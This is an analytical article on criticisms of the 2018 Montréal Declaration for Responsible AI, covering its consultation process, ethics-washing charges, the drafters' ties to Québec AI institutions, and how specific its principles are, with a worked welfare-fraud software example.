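# Criticisms of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI and the charge of ethics washing

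## What the Declaration is and what it is accused of

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (2018) is a list of ten ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate artificial intelligence. It credits eighteen authors, half of them at Université de Montréal and most of the others elsewhere in Québec. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the Montréal research institute Mila. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac launched the project. Endorsement is voluntary and open to anyone, and the Declaration carries no legal duty, monitoring or penalty.

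People still use the Declaration. Obvia, a Québec research network that studies the social effects of AI, turned the ten principles into questions for AI projects in its *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (2025). The critics doubt that such a text changes what anyone does. Some think it does harm by making an industry look well governed before anyone has governed it.

### From the forum to the final text

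The project began at a forum on socially responsible AI, which Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funders, held in Montréal on 2 and 3 November 2017. At its close, the organisers presented a draft by a committee of nine that named seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. In their mid-term report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018), the organisers explain that they deliberately kept the draft schematic and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret it and fill it in. Some of the vagueness that critics later complained about was therefore a procedural choice, at least at that stage.

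The next step, which the organisers called co-construction, consisted of workshops, an online questionnaire and written submissions. About fifteen workshops, held over three months with more than 500 participants, covered education, health, work, the "smart city", and policing and the courts. Small groups read short scenarios set in the near future, such as one about self-driving cars and the fair sharing of the street. They named the ethical problems they expected by 2025, then proposed measures that could be in place between 2018 and 2020.

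Every table, whatever its sector, agreed on three broad remedies: legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI. Participants also raised matters that the seven values did not cover well, namely the environment, prudence and transparency, and they divided justice into two concerns, discrimination and the sharing of benefits. The final list reflected many of these concerns. Justice became equity and diversity, and prudence, sustainable development and solidarity were added. Knowledge was no longer a separate principle, and transparency was covered under democratic participation.

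In September 2018 the team began work on themes that the first scenarios had barely covered, including the environment, propaganda and the media. Voarino, Abrassart and Vézy, who wrote the project's account of the autumn activities, report that those activities contributed to the policy recommendations, partly by repeating proposals from the winter workshops. The Declaration was signed on 4 December 2018 before about 500 people at a Montréal arts centre, as Bengio recounted in *The Montréal Declaration*, published in The Conversation. Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino (2018) published the full record that month in *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence*.

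Alongside the principles, the team made recommendations to governments, including an independent organisation for citizen scrutiny of AI and a coherent policy for auditing and certifying AI systems. Critics who treat the Declaration as a bare list of virtues tend to overlook these recommendations, though they had no more legal force than the principles.

### What the text contains and what a signature means

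The Montréal Declaration has three aims, none of which is enforcement. It seeks to develop an ethical framework for building and deploying AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and to open a national and international forum for discussing equitable, inclusive and ecologically sustainable AI.

The ten principles, in short form, are these:

1. **Well-being:** AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
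2. **Respect for autonomy:** AI should give people more control over their lives and surroundings.
3. **Protection of privacy and intimacy:** AI, and systems that collect and store data, must not intrude on either.
4. **Solidarity:** AI must be compatible with the bonds between people and between generations.
5. **Democratic participation:** AI must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and open to democratic control.
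6. **Equity:** AI must help to create a just society.
7. **Diversity inclusion:** AI must not narrow social and cultural diversity or people's choice of how to live.
8. **Prudence:** everyone who develops AI must try to foresee its harmful consequences and act to avoid them.
9. **Responsibility:** AI must not reduce human responsibility for decisions.
10. **Sustainable development:** AI must respect the environmental limits of the planet.

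Numbered sub-principles spell out each principle. The Declaration concedes in its introduction that the principles "remain general and abstract", and it gives rules for reading them. Their order implies no ranking, though circumstances may lend one principle more weight than another. Readers must interpret the principles together, so that no conflict stops them from being applied, and as a general rule each principle ends where another's field begins. The Declaration allows different interpretations as long as they are coherent, and it adds that politicians and lawyers can translate the principles into their own terms.

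Under these rules, readers must resolve conflicts between principles but get no method for doing so. A hospital that has to trade privacy against well-being learns only that both count and that neither takes priority in advance. This seems consistent with the Declaration's description of itself as an open guidance document, to be revised as the technology and people's experience of it change.

Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's signing page, *I sign the Declaration*, lets visitors sign quickly, either as citizens or on behalf of an organisation or company, and the site keeps public lists of both. The page lists no duties for signatories. It doesn't mention any reports they must file, checks on their conduct or grounds for removing their names.

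### Four charges and a small literature

Much of the criticism predates the final text. By June 2018, people had asked the organisers who was writing the Declaration, what it could change, whether it was a vain exercise for academics, and whether there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics. Some asked whether setting principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. In their mid-term report, the organisers acknowledged that this distrust had historical grounds, but replied that deploring the technology would not stop or redirect it, whereas public deliberation might steer it.

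Since then the objections have settled into four charges:

- **It binds nobody.** Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, a law professor's study of the Declaration, writes that such commitments lack "teeth", whereas licensing regimes, complaints procedures and penalties back up the equally broad codes of engineers and lawyers.
- **It is too broad to guide practice.** The sociologists Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020), in *How to translate artificial intelligence*, complain, in a passage that Raso quotes, that the sub-principles "do not even specifically address AI".
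- **Its authors stood too close to the Montréal AI sector.** Martin (2021), in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, objects that Dilhac worked hand in hand with Bengio and so took part in the rollout of AI that he should have examined from outside.
- **Its consultation did not represent the public.** Raso calls the process opaque and notes that the team included nobody from fields with a long record of criticising technology, such as disability studies and the study of race.

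Very few people have made these charges. Raso searched for every published article on the Declaration and found six, five from the humanities and social sciences, one from computer science and none by legal scholars. The critics also draw on one another. Raso, for example, takes the complaint about the sub-principles from Roberge and colleagues, so when two critics agree, they may be repeating a single reading of the text. Newspaper columnists have criticized the Declaration too, and Martin cites one of them, Olivier Schmouker of the business paper *Les Affaires*, for the point that companies had already crossed many of the limits the Declaration later set.

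Martin's criticism is the most radical of these. He draws on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis and the Québec sociologist Michel Freitag to argue that AI ethics always comes after the fact. In his account, ethicists accept that AI will be developed and ask how to share its benefits and reduce its risks. They no longer ask whether to develop it at all, or for what kind of economy. Martin concludes that their discourse serves to win social acceptance for a course already chosen. His example is the oil company Suncor, which announced that autonomous trucks would replace some 500 truck drivers' jobs while the Declaration was promising a just and equitable society.

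Martin's example of Suncor is weaker than the argument it supports, because people break good laws too and Martin does not present Suncor as a signatory that broke its commitment. But the argument identifies a real gap in the organisers' reply of June 2018, in which they assumed that AI was coming whatever anyone thought of it. Readers who accept that assumption will see the Declaration as a modest attempt to steer AI, while others will think it helped to close the question of whether to accept AI at all.

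### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language or ethical bodies to appear responsible, or to delay regulation, without changing conduct. The term is modelled on "greenwashing". In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt likens it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. The accusation has two versions, which require different evidence.

One version of the ethics washing charge is that a company publishes principles it does not mean, either for publicity or to persuade legislators that no law is needed. To support this charge, the accuser has to show what people intended. The usual target is Big Tech, but universities can also be suspected. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies buy ethics and university ethics labs supply it.

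The other version of the charge concerns effects. Even well-meant principles can take the place of rules if the public and its representatives believe the problem is already being dealt with. To prove this version, an accuser must show that rules would have come sooner or been stricter without the principles. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, whom the Carnegie Council quotes on its page about ethics washing, find that few of the many AI ethics initiatives have had any real impact. Showing this is easier but proves less, because a declaration can achieve little without having delayed any law.

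The charge of ethics washing against the Declaration mostly derives from criticism of companies. Raso never uses the term. She reports that critics often find responsible-AI initiatives, including this one, vague and "co-optable", but her examples of co-option come from corporate ethics teams, such as the one at Google, which dismissed two leading ethics researchers. She also writes that self-regulation of this kind is "not simply performative", because it creates a space in which technologists govern themselves. Her complaint is about who holds power, and it implies that the Declaration has more influence than a charge of ethics washing would suggest.

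Martin comes closest to accusing the Declaration of ethics washing. He calls AI ethics a varnish of social acceptability and reduces the Declaration's principles to an ideological discourse of legitimation. His argument concerns the Declaration's effects, so it would hold even if every author had been sincere. Roberge and colleagues make a similar argument. In Raso's summary, they hold that the Declaration mentions dangers mainly to signal awareness of them, and that criticism ends up neutralised or recycled as justification.

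The organisers' own words count against the motive version of the charge, at least where it alleges that they wanted to keep the law away. In their mid-term report, they listed the participants' demand for legal provisions first among the remedies and said that the legal framework must change in some fields. They also repeated a European advisory group's warning about "ethics shopping", a risk that arises when ethical initiatives multiply without coordination. Bengio wrote at the launch that the principles should form the basis of new rules and laws. Such statements are easy to make, but it would be odd to publish them while hoping to avoid regulation.

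### A test made for ethics offices

Motives are hard to observe, so three researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed in 2025 to set them aside and look at behaviour. They say an organisation engages in ethics washing when it signals a commitment to ethics but its actions do not sufficiently match. They concentrate on one common form, the ethics office that exists for show. Their standard example is the advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later. Its members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year to give advice that Google's engineers were free to ignore.

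The test is whether the office has power inside the organisation. The researchers take three criteria from organisation theory, all of which must hold to some degree. The office must cope with uncertainties that matter to other departments, it must be hard to replace, and it must be central, which means that its work connects with everyone else's and that closing it would quickly and seriously disrupt the organisation. An investigator would therefore ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether the office can refuse it, and whether it has ever done so.

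An ethics office without power is merely symbolic, but the researchers do not call every organisation that has one an ethics washer. They also allow that an organisation with a powerful office may be ethics washing if the office is understaffed, ignores problems when a deadline is near, or covers for misconduct. They hold that anyone who advertises a commitment to ethics owes an answer to people who ask about it in good faith, and that a refusal is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to suspect ethics washing.

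The test is easy to apply directly to the Declaration, but the result is nearly worthless. A public text is not part of any company's workflow. If the website went offline tomorrow, no signatory would have to hold back a product, so the Declaration has no power in the sense the test requires. Any statement of principles, honest or dishonest, would get the same result.

The test works better for the organisations that signed. A company on the public list has sent a signal, and one can ask who applies the ten principles at the company, whether that person can stop a project, and what happened the last time someone tried. The rule about silence also applies to these organisations and to the Declaration's drafters, who promised a lasting forum and a text open to revision and can fairly be asked for both.

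## Who took part and who had influence

In *Démarche et méthodologie*, the organisers' account of the public consultation on the Declaration, Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) claim "strong democratic legitimacy" for its recommendations. Critics have disputed that claim. Raso doubts that the public had much say, and others suspect that the local AI sector had too much influence.

### What happened at the workshops

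Most of the workshops took place between February and May 2018. They were usually three-hour "citizens' cafés" in public libraries. Two full-day sessions, one in Montréal and one in Québec City, drew more experts and organised groups. According to Déclaration de Montréal's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018), the autumn programme added a day in Paris with 26 people, a discussion with a coalition of cultural organisations and an exercise for graduate students.

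A café began with half an hour on AI, its ethical problems and the draft Declaration. Tables of six to ten people then read a scenario and discussed it for an hour with a facilitator. Finally, each table wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020, announcing a measure that Québec had just adopted. Everyone received a booklet with the draft principles, a glossary and examples of possible measures.

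A team of nine wrote eighteen scenarios for the winter sessions, all set in Québec in 2025. In one, a man called Olivier learns from his phone that one of his 126 "digital twins", people whose health profiles resemble his, has depression. A government algorithm recommends that he seek preventive treatment and work fewer hours. In another, an algorithm estimates a woman's risk of reoffending at 80 per cent, and the judge sends her to a new rehabilitation programme on which the algorithm has no data. In a third, a delivery company could cut 1,000 of its 3,000 jobs.

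These scenarios are good for starting an argument, but in nearly all of them the AI system is already in place. Participants therefore begin their discussion after the decision to install it, which is the decision Martin thinks ethicists should question. Dilhac and Abrassart raise that decision in their own chapter, where they ask whether a society should pay for medical chatbots or train more doctors. None of the eighteen scenarios included such a choice about public spending.

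### Who came

The organisers recruited participants through university faculties, research centres and their networks, which brought in many people who already developed or used AI. They tried to reach the general public through social media and partners' websites, but found that the libraries' local efforts worked best.

The published profile shows nearly equal numbers of men and women (122 to 105). Dilhac and Abrassart add that a large majority had education beyond secondary school and that the 19–34 age group dominated. But the chart of men and women covers only 227 people, fewer than half of the "more than 500" the organisers say took part. It had already appeared in Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's June 2018 interim report, so it leaves out everyone who came in the autumn.

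People who choose to attend a workshop on AI differ from a random sample, and adding more volunteers does not correct the difference. In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and the gap between sample and population tends to shrink as the sample grows. When people select themselves, those with an interest in the subject and time to attend are over-represented, and a group ten times as large may be just as skewed. In 2025 Canada's federal government received about 11,000 contributions to a consultation on AI, and civil-society groups still sent a letter of protest.

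The workshop records show how much the discussions depended on who attended. At one library, the eight people at the table on self-driving cars were interested in new technology and walked or cycled with their families. They paid less attention to who is to blame for a crash than to whether rich districts would get smoother traffic and whether people would lose the freedom to wander. The organisers praised this as an original choice of priorities, though it is roughly what might be expected from people who walk and cycle.

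At a discussion café at the Maison d'Haïti in Montréal, secondary-school pupils and retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood considered a scenario about a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as a relationship, with a skill and a "touch of love" that a machine might remove. No other group had raised this about the same scenario. One session with different people produced a new concern, which suggests that the consultation missed others.

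Dilhac and Abrassart's first condition for a good deliberation is that each group should be as mixed as possible in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin. The profile of participants they published covers sex, age, schooling and occupation. By their own standard, the consultation did well on gender and badly on education. The profile leaves out ethnic origin and income, so nobody can check how mixed the participants were in those respects.

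Dilhac and Abrassart draw on the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician, to argue for holding many small workshops. If each member of a group judges independently and is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each person is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. Dilhac and Abrassart concede that people who discuss a question no longer judge it independently. They accept this because well-run discussion makes each participant more competent, and they try to compensate by repeating the exercise with new groups.

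The argument from Condorcet supports the Declaration less than it seems to. Groups recruited through the same networks are likely to share the same blind spots, which repeating the exercise will not remove. Condorcet also assumed that there was a correct answer to find. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the organisers say that questions of public ethics belong to citizens because they require a choice between legitimate interests. If so, who takes part matters more than how many sessions are held.

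People could also contribute in writing. Gibert (2018), in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, counted 83 replies, 17 of them from English speakers, to an online questionnaire of 35 questions. Several respondents already knew a good deal about AI. The written submissions came from individuals and organised groups, including Québec's professional order of engineers. These informed comments were useful, but they did little to correct the workshops' bias towards educated and interested people.

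### From the tables to the text

The list's growth from seven principles to ten is the clearest sign that the consultation had some effect. Tracing the effect of any single comment on the text is much harder. Participants at the table on self-driving cars wanted a principle of security, but the final list has none, though the principle of prudence partly covers it. A group that signed its submission as MAIEM wanted the first principle to refer to reducing suffering instead of promoting well-being, but the team kept well-being. MAIEM also thought that asking developers to work "against the risks" of AI was too weak. That wording was dropped from the principle of responsibility, but the record does not show whether MAIEM's objection was the reason.

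Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that the Declaration is more than a transcript of the workshops and that there is no set formula for choosing principles. Committees of experts analysed the workshop results and drafted the recommendations, which the organisers describe as faithful to the participants' proposals.

The two official summaries of the workshops allow a limited check on that description. In June 2018, the organisers reported that the great majority of participants wanted to prevent monopolies, or even to limit companies' influence through "more coercive and legalistic" measures. According to the final report in December, the great majority wanted to prevent monopolies, or even to limit the influence of *large* companies, but the reference to coercive measures was gone. In the June summary, most participants also insisted that a human must take the final decision, whatever the application.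 In the final report, they wanted this only where fundamental interests were at stake.

The autumn sessions or a closer reading of the notes may explain these edits, and both reports put legal provisions first among the agreed remedies. One change also went against the general softening. The June summary referred to fitting public interests to private ones, and the final report reversed the order. Still, the final summary made the public seem milder than the same organisers had described it six months earlier, which shows how much discretion the writers had in reporting what the public thought.

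### Raso's objections to the process

Raso calls the consultation opaque because she finds it unclear who took part, what kinds of dialogue took place, what information reached the people in charge, and how far participants could dissent. She contrasts it with "agonistic" public rule-making, in which ministries, legislators and civil society openly disagree over several rounds of drafting. She thinks the Declaration's team avoided such conflict because of who was on it.

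The record on the first two questions is better than Raso allows. The final report lists more than 200 participants who agreed to have their names published, and it describes the work of two tables of participants step by step, from their first sticky notes to their newspaper front pages. But Raso complained that such information was not "easily" available, and a list deep inside one part of a long report may not meet that standard.

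The list of names also includes four of the nine people who wrote the 2017 draft (Dilhac, Gibert, Guillaume Chicoisne and Pascale Lehoux) and at least seven others from the team that ran the workshops. The headline figure for participation therefore includes some of the organisers, a problem that Raso does not mention. The organisers mixed the roles because they wanted experts to join in as citizens, so that other participants would defer to them less.

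The evidence on dissent is mixed. Participants did object, sometimes to the whole premise. At the Montréal session on work, the participants at one table, almost all of them researchers and other specialists, chose "technological determinism" as one of their three main concerns. They complained that talk of urgency left no time for an informed democratic debate. They also asked who would share in the gains from AI if companies avoided taxes. They imagined a two-billion-dollar insurance fund, funded by AI's productivity gains, to help workers retrain.

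The written submissions also included dissent. Jean-Claude Ravet, editor of the magazine *Relations*, warned against an ideology that presents AI as inevitable and serves powerful multinationals. Gibert summarised Ravet's attack at length and reported that two submissions described self-regulation as insufficient and called for updated rules and audits.

However, the method gave such objections little chance of surviving. Participants at each table usually voted with coloured stickers and carried three priorities forward, so a minority view could be dropped within the hour. The organisers asked ethicists to point out arguments "known" to be mistaken or biased, which is reasonable for errors of fact but riskier for arguments about values. Dilhac and Abrassart explain the need for moderation with the example of a group that starts out wary of AI and ends up hostile to it, but a group of enthusiasts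 could just as well become more enthusiastic.

Bengio gave a more favorable account in an article at the time of the launch, which Raso quotes, writing that the Declaration rested on a "vast consensus" and that the process had included "all forms of expertise". The record supports a consensus on a few broad remedies, but it does not show that participants approved the final ten principles, because most of the workshops ended before the team had settled them. The claim about expertise is harder to defend, because Raso found gaps in the drafting team's expertise, including race and disability studies, media studies, and science and technology studies (the study of how science and technology develop in society).

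Raso is mostly right about this, though less so about science and technology studies. Lehoux, who worked on the 2017 draft, belongs to the school of public health at Université de Montréal and studies the social side of health technology, which is close to that field. The workshops also used the "hybrid forum", a meeting of experts and lay people on equal terms, which came from a book co-written by Michel Callon, one of the field's founders. The wider research team included a doctoral student in communication. The gaps in race and disability studies remain, because the diversity coordinator from IVADO and the coordinator of patient partnerships advised the project but did not write its text.

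### A small circle and a lot of public money

The other line of criticism starts from the organisations around the Declaration. Colleret and the historian and sociologist of science Yves Gingras, both at Université du Québec à Montréal, mapped the people who ran and advised Québec's AI institutions in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (2020). They collected the membership of boards and advisory committees from public sources and drew two networks, one linking organisations that have people in common and the other linking people who sit on the same bodies.

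The study found that a handful of people both advised governments on AI and managed the institutions that received public AI funding. Since 2016, governments and public investors had announced at least $960 million for AI in Québec (all sums are in Canadian dollars). More than half was for Mila, IVADO, IVADO Labs (an IVADO offshoot that works with companies) and Scale AI (a consortium that promotes AI in supply chains). The businesswoman Hélène Desmarais chaired or co-chaired the boards of several of these bodies, which, according to the study, made her one of the managers of more than 40 per cent of the public funds.

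Bengio had the widest influence of the Declaration's authors. He led Mila and had co-founded Element AI, a Montréal company that sold AI to businesses. Colleret and Gingras found that Element AI was represented, mainly through him, in every organisation created by public investment since 2016. According to their study, four of these organisations (Mila, IVADO with IVADO Labs, Scale AI and a start-up programme called Creative Destruction Lab) had been promised a total of nearly $570 million. Element AI received about $137 million in public loans and investment, most of which came in 2019 from the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which manages public pension money.

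The clearest example of a conflict of interest involves COGIA, the committee that advised Québec on its AI strategy. Colleret and Gingras describe its members as essentially the managers of the province's AI research institutions. In 2018 COGIA recommended that the government spend $80 million over five years on Mila. One of the committee's two chairs, Guy Breton, was then rector of Université de Montréal, which had helped found both Mila and IVADO and was running the Declaration project that year.

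These findings describe the setting in which the Declaration was written and bear only indirectly on its text. Colleret and Gingras set out to explain how research funding became concentrated, and their network does not include the Declaration. Their data on board membership also date from September 2019, nine months after the signing. Critics who cite the study against the Declaration therefore have to make the connection themselves.

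### The drafters and their ties

The committee of nine that wrote the first draft is the best place to look for that link, because it set the terms of the later public discussion. Dilhac and Abrassart list its members and their affiliations.

| Drafter | Main position | Tie to Mila or IVADO |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science, Université de Montréal | Both |
| Guillaume Chicoisne | Scientific programmes, IVADO | IVADO |
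| Marc-Antoine Dilhac | Philosophy, Université de Montréal | None listed |
| Vincent Gautrais | Law, Université de Montréal | None listed |
| Martin Gibert | Ethics adviser to IVADO | IVADO |
| Pascale Lehoux | Public health, Université de Montréal | None listed |
| Joëlle Pineau | Computer science, McGill University | Mila |
| Peter Railton | Philosophy, University of Michigan | None listed |
| Christine Tappolet | Philosophy, Université de Montréal | None listed |

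Four of the nine committee members had ties to Mila or IVADO, and at least two also had ties to a company. Colleret and Gingras list Bengio with Element AI and Pineau with Facebook among the Mila researchers who received publicly funded chairs in 2018 and 2019. Nine of the twenty researchers on that list had an industrial affiliation, so this was common at Mila. But the committee had more philosophers than computer scientists. Gibert was both an ethicist and an employee of an AI institute. He helped write the draft and the scenarios, then wrote the summary of the public's written comments on the draft.

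The known backers were mostly public. They included the university, the Fonds de recherche du Québec and Canada's embassy in Paris, which made the workshop there possible. Another partner was CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that distributed federal money for AI, including $44 million for Mila. CIFAR got most of its funds from the federal government and a smaller part from Facebook and the Royal Bank of Canada, so corporate money was indirectly involved.

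In the year to March 2019, Mila received about $14.5 million from governments and less than half a million from corporate sponsorship and research contracts combined. These figures fit poorly with the simplest version of the suspicion, that industry paid for a friendly code of ethics. Mila's leaders depended far more on politicians and taxpayers than on companies, which gave them a different interest, in a public that trusted AI enough to keep funding it. Raso makes a related point when she describes responsible AI as neither quite private nor quite public.

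Such an interest gives people a reason to slant a text, but does not show that they did. Some of the evidence suggests they did not. IVADO was paying Gibert when he discussed a submission that favoured gentle, preventive regulation of privacy. He wondered in reply whether the power of the digital multinationals might also call for "muscular", coercive measures, a question that an adviser protecting the industry would be unlikely to raise.

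Influence is harder to detect in what a text leaves out. People whose careers depend on AI can produce a consultation that takes AI's growth for granted without censoring anyone, because the assumption will seem natural to them. The eighteen scenarios are consistent with that kind of influence, but also with a sincere wish to prepare the public for a technology that was coming anyway. The affiliations don't show which explanation is right, but they give readers a reason to check the wording of the principles for themselves. They also gave the drafters a reason to have someone with no stake in the sector summarize the public comments.

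## Whether the principles are specific enough to guide a decision

Vagueness is a common complaint about AI ethics. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of the academic literature, lists it among the reasons organisations hesitate to adopt ethical principles, since it is unclear what "fairness" or "human dignity" requires of a working system. A fair test of this complaint against the Declaration has to include its 62 sub-principles.

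### Who sets the terms

Roberge and colleagues studied the Declaration as a piece of public persuasion. They used Michel Callon's idea of "translation", which describes how people with a stake in a new technology put loose hopes and fears into words that others accept. The Declaration's organisers had used another of Callon's ideas, the "hybrid forum", for their workshops. Roberge and colleagues compared the Declaration with Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to the US Congress and the gradual arrival of "killer robots" in warfare. They treated the Declaration as a prime example of how interested parties set the terms of a debate "while avoiding substantive commitment".

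As Raso summarises the argument, the Declaration defines in advance the problems it offers to solve, and so limits the part each group can play in solving them. If the problem is how to develop AI responsibly, for instance, developers have an obvious role, but people who oppose developing it have none. Roberge and colleagues add that the text avoids the questions of whether AI technologies are safe and whether some kinds of surveillance should be illegal.

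The wording only partly supports this. Clause 8.3 (the third sub-principle of the eighth principle) requires safety tests before an AI system goes on the market, and clause 2.2 rules out systems that impose a way of life through oppressive surveillance. Both are commitments, but no clause names an existing technology that ought to be illegal, so a company that sells facial recognition can conclude that its own products are not "oppressive".

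Their complaint that the sub-principles "do not even specifically address AI" is wrong if taken literally, because 54 of the 62 mention AI or AI systems. A more generous reading is that the clauses would still make sense if "AI" were replaced with "technology". Clause 1.1, which requires AI to help people improve their living conditions, health and working conditions, could apply equally to a bus service, but clause 5.9, which entitles people to know whether they are dealing with a chatbot or a person, is specific to AI. Read this way, the complaint fits much of the well-being principle and very little of the principles on democratic participation and responsibility.

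### Raso's two distinctions

Raso read the Declaration alongside policy documents from several countries, attended industry events, and interviewed technologists and ethicists. She focuses on government decisions, such as who may cross a border or receive benefits, and argues that two distinctions in the Declaration make these decisions harder to regulate.

Raso disputes the declaration's distinction between artificial and natural intelligence. According to the preamble, machines can now do complex tasks, such as processing large quantities of information, that people once thought only natural intelligence could do. Raso replies that nobody ever did such tasks alone. People needed colleagues, files, instruments and institutions, and computers depend on the people who design them and who collect and label their data. A decision about someone's benefits comes from officials, software, databases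 and office rules working together, and a text that separates machine from human will leave out most of that process.

The Declaration addresses this more than Raso suggests. Clause 6.4 covers working conditions throughout an AI system's life, from mining to data processing, and clause 6.5 treats users' online activity as labour that creates value. However, these clauses concern fairness to workers and don't explain how a decision comes about. The wording of the text also supports Raso, since most clauses state what AI systems must do and only a handful name a person or body that has to act. She would prefer principles that assign specific duties to people according to their place in the system, which the Declaration rarely does.

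She also criticises the distinction between future harms and those of the present and past. She points out that even the title refers to the "development" of AI, as though AI had yet to arrive, and that the text presents harms as possibilities when researchers had already documented many of them. The workshop scenarios, all set in 2025, support her criticism, but some of the Declaration's wording does not. Under clause 6.1, AI must not "reproduce" discrimination, which implies that discrimination already exists. The glossary entry on path dependency also includes a warning that training data can reinforce old ways of organising things that people now contest. The drafters evidently knew that systems learn from data that reflects a flawed past, but they named no system that had already caused harm.

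### Race, gender and "sentient beings"

Raso's harshest claim is that, under the equity principle, hierarchies based on race, gender or immigration status "appear perfectly acceptable". She infers this from clause 6.2, which says AI must help to eliminate domination based on differences of "power, wealth, or knowledge". But she does not quote clause 6.1, which contradicts her inference by requiring developers to design and train AI so that it does not create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination based on social, sexual, ethnic, cultural or religious differences, "among other things".

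A narrower version of the criticism can be supported. One of the two clauses requires AI to help end domination based on wealth, while the other requires only that it avoid discriminating by race and gender. The list of differences also became shorter during the revision. According to Gibert, the 2017 draft named age and mental and physical abilities, but clause 6.1 names neither. The phrase "among other things" presumably covers both, but a critic who had noticed that the team included nobody from disability studies would have found better evidence in these omissions than in the clause Raso chose.

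Raso also asks what the "sentient beings" of the first principle are. She connects the phrase with longtermism, a movement concerned with the far future, and transhumanism, which is concerned with the technological enhancement of human beings. She accuses some of these movements' leading figures of favouring policies close to eugenics, and she fears that a responsible AI system could divide people into sentient and non-sentient groups. Part of her alarm comes from her fieldwork, during which a leading AI developer told her seriously in 2023 that AI systems should have the right to marry and to adopt children. Ngaketcha (2025), in *A Technoprogressist Reading of the Declaration of Montreal on A.I*, also links the Declaration to transhumanism, but because of its optimism about AI.

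The drafters more probably had animals in mind. Gibert, one of them, wrote that the principle covered all sentient beings as well as humans, and that the lack of any objection might reflect changing attitudes to non-human animals. The online questionnaire asked whether it was acceptable for an autonomous weapon to kill an animal and for an AI to run a slaughterhouse. Clause 4.5 mentions "non-human animals". Gibert later helped to launch a separate declaration against animal exploitation. Almost 550 academics signed it, according to GRÉEA's *Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*. Its text, reproduced in Animal Ethics' *The Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*, counts mammals, birds, fish and many invertebrates as sentient. In this usage, "sentient" distinguishes animals, along with every human being who can feel anything, from plants and stones.

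The discussion did touch on machines, as the questionnaire also asked whether anyone should develop an AI that could feel well-being. One respondent preferred an AI that understood well-being to one that felt it, because a system that can feel good can also feel bad. Gibert considered the question very speculative because existing systems were so far from feeling anything. The glossary defines "filter bubble" and "chatbot" but not "sentient", and a definition would have prevented the misunderstanding.

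### Where the text is specific

The revision made some of the Declaration more precise. The draft's democracy principle was a single sentence about informed participation and debate, and one group that commented found it rather vague. The final principle has ten clauses, including some of the most exact in the document. The table compares clauses that an outsider could check with looser ones from the same principle.

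| Principle | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | AI must not imitate human features in ways that could make people mistake it for a human (2.6) | AI must let people fulfil their own moral objectives (2.1) |
| Privacy and intimacy | AI should offer users the option to disconnect at regular intervals (3.3) | People must have extensive control over their personal data (3.6) |
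| Democratic participation | Everyone must have access to the code of public authorities' decision-making algorithms, unless misuse would pose a high risk of serious danger (5.5) | AI research should remain open and accessible to all (5.10) |
| Equity | AI must not create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination (6.1) | AI must help to eliminate relationships of domination (6.2) |
| Responsibility | Only human beings may take the decision to kill (9.3) | A human must take other serious decisions "where time and circumstance permit" (9.2) |

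Most of the Declaration's precise clauses cover procedure, including who makes decisions, who may see the code, and what people must be told. Nearly all of its clauses about results, such as a fairer society or richer human relationships, are vague. The Declaration is therefore more useful to someone who has already decided to use an AI system than to someone deciding whether to use one.

### A welfare agency buys fraud software

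Suppose a welfare agency wants software that scores benefit claims and flags some for a fraud check. An official then reviews each flagged claim and may suspend payments.

The Declaration helps least with deciding whether to buy the software at all. Clause 6.3 requires AI to bring benefits for all by reducing social inequalities and vulnerabilities. An opponent could argue that the software breaks this clause because it puts only poor people under suspicion, while the agency's director could answer that the money recovered will go to honest claimants. Both readings are coherent, and the Declaration's rules of interpretation require only coherence. Clause 1.4 allows AI to cause "ill-being" if it lets "us" reach a higher well-being than we otherwise could. The clause does not settle whether taxpayers' savings can outweigh a claimant's distress, and Raso is right to ask who would decide.

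If the agency goes ahead, the transparency clauses specify what it must do. It must publish the code. The agency would probably object that cheats could study the code to evade detection, but the exception in clause 5.5 applies only to a high risk of serious danger, and a related clause (8.2) refers to public health and safety, so lost money hardly qualifies. Under clause 5.2, the agency must also give a claimant who loses benefits the main factors behind the decision, in language they understand and in the form one would expect from a human official. Telling the claimant only that the computer flagged them would not be enough.

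Clause 5.8 gives people the right to know if an AI system made a decision about them. The agency can easily get around this by replying that the official made the decision. Clause 9.2 requires a human to make the final decision, freely and with the relevant information, but an official with three minutes for each file may accept whatever the software suggests. Raso describes this kind of joint decision. No clause covers the official's workload or training, or what happens to an official who keeps disagreeing with the software.

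Clause 8.3 requires "strict" reliability without giving a number. The only number is in the glossary, which defines reliability as a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent. If software screened 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 were fraudulent, and classified 90 per cent of each group correctly, it would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones. About 84 per cent of the flagged claims would be honest. At 51 per cent accuracy, the software would flag about 48,000 honest claims. A single success rate also does not distinguish between missing a fraudulent claim and accusing an honest person.

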